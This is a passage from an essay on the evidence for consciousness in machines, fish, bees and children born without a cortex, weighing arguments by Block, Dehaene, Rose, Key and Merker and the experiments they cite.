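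Block's argument doesn't support the claim made by Dehaene and his colleagues, because it assumes a functional likeness that they say is missing. Block asks whether a finding about the realizer can still reduce the likeness's value as evidence. Their point is closer to the example of the recording in the box, or to an imaginary machine that Block described to Carroll. Its programmers work out in advance a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour, and the machine looks up the replies in a table. It would pass for a person in conversation, but anyone who found the table would learn that it lacked a person's mental organisation. Even a deflationist can accept that finding the table, like finding the recording, removes the evidence for consciousness.

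We could make a parallel argument about processing. If every computation behind a machine's conversation were of a kind that people perform without experience, its conversation would be weaker evidence that it was conscious. Many people who disagree about brain tissue could accept this. But anyone making the argument would need to show that *every* relevant computation was of this kind, and Dehaene and his colleagues said only that the machines of 2017 "mostly" performed such computations. They would also need some idea of why those computations are unconscious in people. *Does neural computation feel like something?* notes that experience accompanies only certain levels of the brain's computation, and that the reason is unclear. As with the pituitary state, the reason might be where the results go, and a machine might send them somewhere else.

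Aru, Larkum and Shine, in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, give a different reason for doubting that language models are conscious. They point out that language models lack the back-and-forth signalling between the thalamus and the cortex that many theories connect with consciousness. One can accept that machines lack something our conscious states have without thinking that machines share anything with our unconscious states, so this argument is closer to McLaughlin's case against Data than to the pituitary example.

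Dehaene and his colleagues also meant something different from Block by "conscious". They thought a machine with both of the missing computations would behave as though it were conscious, and they were inclined to think that experience is nothing more than such computations. Block, who published a response to their article with six other researchers in 2018, regards wide availability as access consciousness and self-monitoring as a sophisticated form of it. On his view, adding those computations to a machine would give it more of the functional evidence that Data already provides, but would leave open what its realizers contribute.

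## Fish, insects and children born without a cortex

Zoologists sometimes reason about real animals much as Block reasons about the isomorph. In *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain*, Rose (2002) claimed that fish can't feel pain. He wrote that people are unaware of the neurons in the hypothalamus that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and hormones, and of activity in the cerebellum, the brainstem and the spinal cord. Fish have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cerebral cortex, so Rose thought it "entirely logical" that they experience none of their brain activity. On his view, the parts of a hooked trout's brain that make it thrash are of kinds that work in people without any feeling.

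A trout's behaviour is less like ours than a superficial isomorph's is. A trout can't say that its lip hurts or wonder whether other trout feel the same, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the isomorph's likeness to us multiplied the odds of consciousness by 8. If a trout's behaviour only doubles them, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and a defeater has less evidence to cancel.

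Block could also stipulate that the isomorph has the same kinds of brain states as we do, but biologists mostly have to work with homologous structures, which two species inherited from a common ancestor and which may now have different functions. For example, two of the tiny bones that carry sound through the human middle ear are homologous to bones in a lizard's jaw joint.

Rose relies on this point himself. Some of his opponents argued that fish can feel emotions because they have a counterpart of the amygdala. Rose replied that homologous structures don't necessarily have the same function, and that the fish's version lacks the connections to frontal cortex that ours has. But if a fish's amygdala may function differently from ours, its brainstem may too, and by Rose's own account the brainstem controls most of what a fish does. The fact that we aren't aware of our own brainstem is therefore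 weak evidence about what a fish experiences.

### The case against pain in fish

Rose also distinguishes pain, which is an experience, from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull her foot away from a pinprick that she can't feel. Rose describes patients who were awake but had lost the functions of their cortex. One of them grimaced and cried out when an examiner pressed hard on the bone behind the ears. Such patients may even push at the examiner's hands.

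After experimenters removed the small cerebral hemispheres of fish, the fish still found food, swam in schools, spawned and fled from harmful stimuli. Rose concludes that the brainstem and spinal cord produce a fish's reactions to injury, as they produce a grimace in a person.

In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Key (2014) tried to identify which features of the cortex matter for pain. He thinks pain requires separate sensory areas, maps of the body's surface, layers, small columns of connected cells, and strong connections both within and between regions. Other structures that work the same way could replace the cortex, and he thinks birds have them. The fish pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, has no layers, and signals from the eyes seem to spread diffusely across it instead of forming several connected maps. The fish midbrain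 does have layers, but Key thinks it lacks the necessary two-way connections. *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) defends the same conclusion with the principle that structure determines function.

Rose and Key argue mostly from absence, claiming that pain in people needs something that fish lack. Their argument is closer to McLaughlin's case against Data than to the pituitary example. Rose's remark about the hypothalamus adds an argument from overlap, that what fish have instead is unconscious in us. To satisfy P3, this would have to be true of every part of a fish's brain. It is least convincing for the pallium, because the human pallium includes the cortex.

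### What injured fish do

In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of rainbow trout. Trout that received salt water or no injection began feeding again after about 80 minutes, but those injected with venom or acid took nearly three hours. Some of the injured fish rocked from side to side on the bottom of the tank, and some rubbed their lips in the gravel. The researchers also recorded from 58 receptors on the heads of trout and classified 22 as nociceptors, which respond to damaging stimuli.

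In a second experiment, they put a tower of brightly coloured Lego bricks into the tank. Trout usually keep away from unfamiliar objects, and those injected with salt water kept away from the tower. Those injected with acid went close to it, as if something were distracting them, but were more cautious if they had also been given morphine. Sarah Millsopp and Peter Laming reported in 2008 that goldfish fed less in a part of the tank where they received electric shocks, and less still when the shocks were stronger. The longer the fish had gone without food, the more willing they were to return there.

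Critics dispute both the results and their meaning. When Nathan Newby and Don Stevens repeated the acid test in 2008, they didn't see the rocking or rubbing. Rose and colleagues (2014) objected that some researchers count a reaction as pain if it is "more than a simple reflex", although people do many complicated things unconsciously. Key expects a fish in pain to protect its injury, but fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin still swim continuously against a current. This is weaker evidence against pain than it seems, because a fish in a current has to swim or drift away.

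The effect of morphine is also hard to interpret. Rose says that morphine works in the brainstem and spinal cord, so it could calm a fish without relieving any conscious pain. Key describes experiments in which an irritant made rats lick their paws even when their forebrains were disconnected. Morphine reduced the licking only if the forebrain was connected. If the same were true of trout, it would be harder to dismiss morphine's effect on them as a change in reflexes. Nobody knows where morphine acts in fish, but testing it on injured trout without a forebrain would help to find out.

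Learning gives better evidence that the forebrain is involved. Once a fish has learned to expect a shock after a light, it reacts to the light much as it would to the shock. According to a 2026 review, *Fish welfare in a changing world*, this learned reaction depends on the dorsomedial pallium, a possible counterpart of part of the amygdala. Key agrees that fish without a forebrain are slower to learn to avoid a shock, though they escape from one just as quickly. So a fish's escape may be a brainstem reflex, but its fear of the light also involves the forebrain. Rose would say the fear is unconscious too, because he thinks activity in the human amygdala is felt only if it also registers in the neocortex.

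Goldfish may also pass a version of the test that Shea suggested. In 2004 Manuel Portavella and colleagues found that goldfish could learn to avoid a shock signalled by a light, even with a time gap between the two. Damage to the lateral pallium, a counterpart of the hippocampus, impaired this learning but not learning without a gap. People seem to learn a blink response across such a gap only when they can report the connection between the signal and what follows it. But fruit flies can learn to associate a smell with a shock across a gap, so if the test is trusted for fish, it should probably be taken seriously for flies too.

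*Fish can show emotional fever* reports that zebrafish chose warmer water after 15 minutes confined in a net, which raised their body temperature by two to four degrees. Stress can also raise people's temperature, and temperature regulation is Block's first example of a process we don't feel. However, the fish warmed themselves by choosing where to swim, and the experiments with rats that worked a heat lamp showed that choosing warmth can depend on different parts of the brain from shivering.

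In 2025 Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimated that a trout suffocating in air at slaughter has about 10 minutes of moderate to intense pain, with a range of roughly 2 to 22 minutes. They had to assume that trout feel pain, so their estimate isn't independent evidence that trout do. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, a review from February 2026, cites a more cautious conclusion from the European Food Safety Authority, that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear".

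### Whether pain needs a cortex

Dozens of scientists and philosophers published replies to Key's 2016 article. Elwood (2016) points out in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion* that many kinds of animal see well with completely different eyes and nervous systems. Manzotti argues that what mammals need to feel pain may not be necessary for every organism. Trout, for example, breathe without the lungs that mammals need.

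These comparisons show that one structure can often take over another's function, which a phenomenal realist can accept without concluding that fish feel anything.

Evidence from people is more useful here. The University of Texas at Arlington (UTA, 2021) described research on patients with brain damage, including a man called Roger. Disease had destroyed several regions of his brain that scientists often associate with pain, but he still felt pain and was more sensitive to it than average. The researchers concluded that no single region of cortex seems necessary for pain to be unpleasant. Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, argues that some cortical regions contribute directly to human pain at particular times without being indispensable to it. However, Roger still had a lot of cortex, and Rose never claimed that pain has a single centre.

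Tye uses Newton's rule to argue that fish feel pain. He says their lack of a neocortex doesn't defeat the inference, because birds don't have a layered neocortex either, and some children born without most of their cortex seem to have feelings. The point about birds won't persuade Key, who thinks a bird's forebrain is wired much like a cortex and a fish's isn't, but the children are a more serious problem for him.

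Derbyshire accepts that circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, "raw" pain, and thinks the cortex is obviously necessary only for explicitly knowing that one is in pain. Phenomenal consciousness doesn't require such knowledge, so Derbyshire concedes most of what Tye needs.

The main disagreement about fish pain is therefore over P3, because Rose and Key haven't shown that everything in a fish's brain is of a kind that is unconscious in humans. Elwood and Manzotti would also reject P4 for fish, since they doubt that human mechanisms show what other animals need in order to feel pain.

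### Fish vision and blindsight

The case for an overlap is more specific in vision. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as DB, who was blind in much of the left half of his visual field after surgery on his right visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there, but when they persuaded him to guess, he correctly pointed to a light, or told a horizontal line from a vertical one, far more often than expected by chance.

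Some signals from the eyes bypass the primary visual cortex and go to the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. In 2010 Marco Tamietto and colleagues tested its role in another man with blindsight, GY, using a shade of purple that the colliculus hardly responds to. Grey squares in his blind field activated his colliculus and sped up his responses to squares he could see, but purple squares did neither. The colliculus probably isn't the only route around the primary visual cortex. In the same year, Michael Schmid and colleagues found that monkeys with damage to that area lost their remaining vision when a drug silenced part of the thalamus.

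The optic tectum is the fish's counterpart of the superior colliculus. In young zebrafish, nearly all the nerve fibres from the eye reach the tectum, whereas in monkeys only about a tenth reach the colliculus. If vision that depends on the colliculus is unconscious in people, fish may have something like blindsight all the time, and may dodge a net without consciously seeing it.

However, the tectum may do in fish much of what the cortex does in us. Cait Newport and colleagues trained archerfish, which catch insects by spitting water at them, to spit at a picture of one human face. In 2016 they reported that the fish could distinguish this face from 44 new ones with about 80 per cent accuracy. By contrast, people with blindsight are usually poor at recognising even simple shapes, and they rarely use information from their blind field unless someone asks them to guess. The comparison is weakened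 because signals from the archerfish's eyes also reach the pallium, and we don't know how much of the fish's ability is due to the tectum.

Acting on visual information without a prompt doesn't prove that an animal has visual experience. Nicholas Humphrey worked for years with Helen, a monkey who had lost nearly all her primary visual cortex. She learned to walk around obstacles and pick up currants from the floor. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig later tested monkeys with damage on one side of the brain. The monkeys could reach accurately for a light on the affected side, but when they could also signal that there was no light, they usually did. So Helen may have seen nothing in the ordinary sense, even though she moved around much as a fish does.

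It is also uncertain whether the colliculus underlies only unconscious states in people. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, cites a scanning study of an illusion that combines sights and sounds. The colliculus was active when people experienced the illusion, although the stimuli were the same on trials when they didn't. The cortex could have caused this activity, but the result at least shows that activity in the colliculus varies with what people experience. Phillips, whose review of *Blockheads!* came up earlier, has argued that blindsight is a degraded form of conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. If he is right, blindsight is not evidence that vision through the colliculus is unconscious.

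In 2025 Peng Cui, Andreas Kardamakis and colleagues reported that circuits within the mouse's superior colliculus can compare the centre of a scene with its surroundings without help from the cortex. The circuits contain local loops, which recurrent processing theory treats as important for experience. The finding weakens the assumption that the tectum can't do what the cortex does, but it doesn't show that these loops give a mouse or a fish any experience.

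The dispute here is mainly about P4. Suppose the colliculus is unconscious in people. Whether this should make us doubt that fish see consciously depends on whether it is unconscious because of how it works or because the cortex has taken over most of vision in humans.

### Bees as natural zombies

Fish brains have the same general plan as ours. Insects and vertebrates last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and counterparts of our brain structures are much harder to find in a bee. American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* describes an older view of social insects as "reflex machines" that follow preprogrammed routines and have no internal representation of the world.

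Sean Allen-Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, thinks that bees may be intelligent and still feel nothing, which would make them what he calls natural zombies. He challenges theories, such as Tye's, that explain consciousness by how an animal represents the world and uses those representations, without requiring it to have thoughts about its own mind. These theories are attractive partly because they seem to allow many animals to be conscious. But they also have to explain why a blindsight patient's representation of a light isn't conscious. Allen-Hermanson argues that any adequate explanation will rule out consciousness in bees and most other non-mammals, because their vision is comparable to blindsight.

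This overlap is in what the processes do, since a bee has no superior colliculus. The argument is therefore closer to the one Dehaene and his colleagues made about machines than to Block's. Someone who thinks bees use visual information more flexibly than blindsight patients do could reject it without appealing to brain tissue.

Recent experiments give some support to that answer. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some heated to a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the sugar water in the cooler ones was equally sweet, but used them more when it was weaker. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with the feeders, so they must have weighed heat against sugar in the brain. In 2025 a team including Cwyn Solvi and Fei Peng reported in *Science* that bumblebees approached ambiguous colours more readily after meeting a bee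 that had just had a sugary treat. The researchers interpreted this as the spread of a positive mood, but a bee could presumably become more optimistic in its choices without feeling happy.

Andrew Barron, who studies bees, and the philosopher Colin Klein take the opposite approach from Allen-Hermanson. They argued in 2016 that insects can have experiences because insect brains are organised like a part of the human brain that does support experience. In a follow-up, Klein and Barron (2016) say they rely especially on Merker, who thinks the midbrain and nearby structures are enough for basic consciousness in people.

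Merker begins with the problem of what an animal should do next, which depends on what it needs, what is around it, and how its body is positioned. A hungry animal may do better to take a small piece of food in front of it than to turn around for a larger one. Merker proposes that the roof of the midbrain combines this information into a single model of a body in the middle of a world, and that to have such a model is to be conscious in the most basic sense.

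Barron and Klein find a similar arrangement in insects, particularly in the central complex, which tracks the direction the insect is facing and helps control its movement. They don't find it in nematode worms. A hungry worm moves about more, whereas a hungry ant or bee can return to where it has found food.

On this argument, a mechanism that bees share with us is evidence that bees are conscious. Barron and Klein can accept P4 and deny that insects are an overlap case, because they think the mechanism is conscious in people. But the similarity they describe is in how the brains are organised, and insect and vertebrate brains differ greatly in their cells and wiring. Block could agree that bees have this organisation and still ask whether the way their brains implement it is enough for experience.

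The argument also depends on Merker being right about people. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the midbrain's organisation supports experience in people, and an independent 50 per cent chance that insects share whatever makes it do so, the chance that both claims are true is only 20 per cent. (These figures are invented too.) In *The Connectomic Revolution*, Barron treats whether honey bees have minds as an open question and leans towards thinking that they are conscious.

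### Children with hydranencephaly

Some of Merker's evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. According to *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*, a review from December 2024, the condition affects fewer than one in 10,000 newborns, and the likely cause is a blockage of the arteries that supply the hemispheres. The brainstem usually survives. Many of these children die young, but with good care some live for decades.

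Doctors routinely class children born without a cortex as vegetative, but in 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four at home and found all four conscious by ordinary neurological criteria. Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of their messages, saving about 1,200 that contained useful observations. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were 10 months to 5 years old. He recorded four hours of video during the week, which included visits to Disney World.

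Merker describes children who smiled, laughed, cried and arched their backs when something upset them. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys, tunes and videos. When a familiar adult played with them, their smiles could build to giggles and then to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used a switch to turn on a toy, and looked pleased when it worked. Some also had absence seizures, in which a person briefly becomes unresponsive, and their parents could tell when a child was "back". Merker gives this considerable weight because an absence seizure is normally a lapse of consciousness.

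Merker concludes that the upper brainstem can support experience by itself, and that the cortex mainly enriches its content. He adds that rats without a cortex still groom, play, mate and raise young. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* notes that if Merker is right, nearly all vertebrates have at least this basic consciousness, because their brainstems share a similar design. Solms quotes Merker's observations at length in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* and draws on them for his own theory.

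An obvious objection is that most of these children have some cortex left. Merker replies that the remaining tissue is often abnormal or disconnected, and that these children usually hear better than they see, even though they are more likely to have some visual cortex than any auditory cortex. This is good evidence that their hearing depends on the brainstem, but weaker evidence about their feelings, because the cortex that sometimes survives along the midline could be contributing to those. Merker's best answer is a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She too smiled, and an autopsy found no neural tissue above the thalamus.

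Merker's method also has weaknesses. Loving parents may read more into a child's expressions than a stranger would, and the families who join such a group may not be typical. Shewmon's report covered only four children. Experiments could test whether a child can tell two voices apart, with observers who don't know which voice is playing. That would rule out some mistakes about what she can do, but it wouldn't show whether she feels anything.

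Other critics accept that the children behave as described but dispute what the behaviour means. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but thinks phenomenal consciousness needs the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that the children's behaviour doesn't seem to require reflective consciousness. Merker never claimed it did, so Coenen's objection is more important.

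A philosophy blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, proposes checking whether the children's sleep alternates between phases like REM sleep, in which people often have vivid dreams, and phases like non-REM sleep. Such alternation would be some evidence that they have experiences. But Michel Jouvet found in the 1960s that cats still have something like REM sleep after losing everything above the brainstem. A child's brainstem could therefore produce the phases whether or not she dreamed, and both Merker and those who deny that the brainstem supports experience would expect the same result.

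How one interprets the behaviour of Rose's patients and Merker's children depends heavily on what one already believes about the cortex. Both groups react to what happens to them, but Rose treats a patient's grimace as unconscious partly because the patient's cortex isn't working, while Merker thinks nobody should rule out awareness on that ground. The children also learn, play and have preferences, so it takes a stronger reason to discount their behaviour as evidence of consciousness than to discount a grimace.

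New evidence suggests that structures below the cortex do more than keep people awake. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues reported recordings from patients who had electrodes in the thalamus as part of a headache treatment. The patients looked for a very faint pattern and reported with eye movements whether they had seen it. Activity in some inner parts of the thalamus distinguished seen patterns from missed ones earlier than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. The researchers described the thalamus as a gate that works with the cortex. This fits Coenen's view at least as well as Merker's, because the patients had both a thalamus and a cortex.

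The dispute about these children is over P3. If Merker is right, the upper brainstem underlies experience in some humans, so it isn't the kind of mechanism that underlies only unconscious states in humans. Rose would then lose his main reason for thinking that a fish's brainstem is unconscious. He might reply that the brainstem supports experience only in people who developed without a cortex. Merker sees no need to suppose that the children's brains reorganised themselves in this way. Even if they did, the reply wouldn't help Rose much, because a fish also develops without a neocortex.

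The pituitary example would be largely unaffected. Merker's system includes parts of the hypothalamus, but the cells that trigger the pituitary to release a hormone could still be unconscious in all humans.
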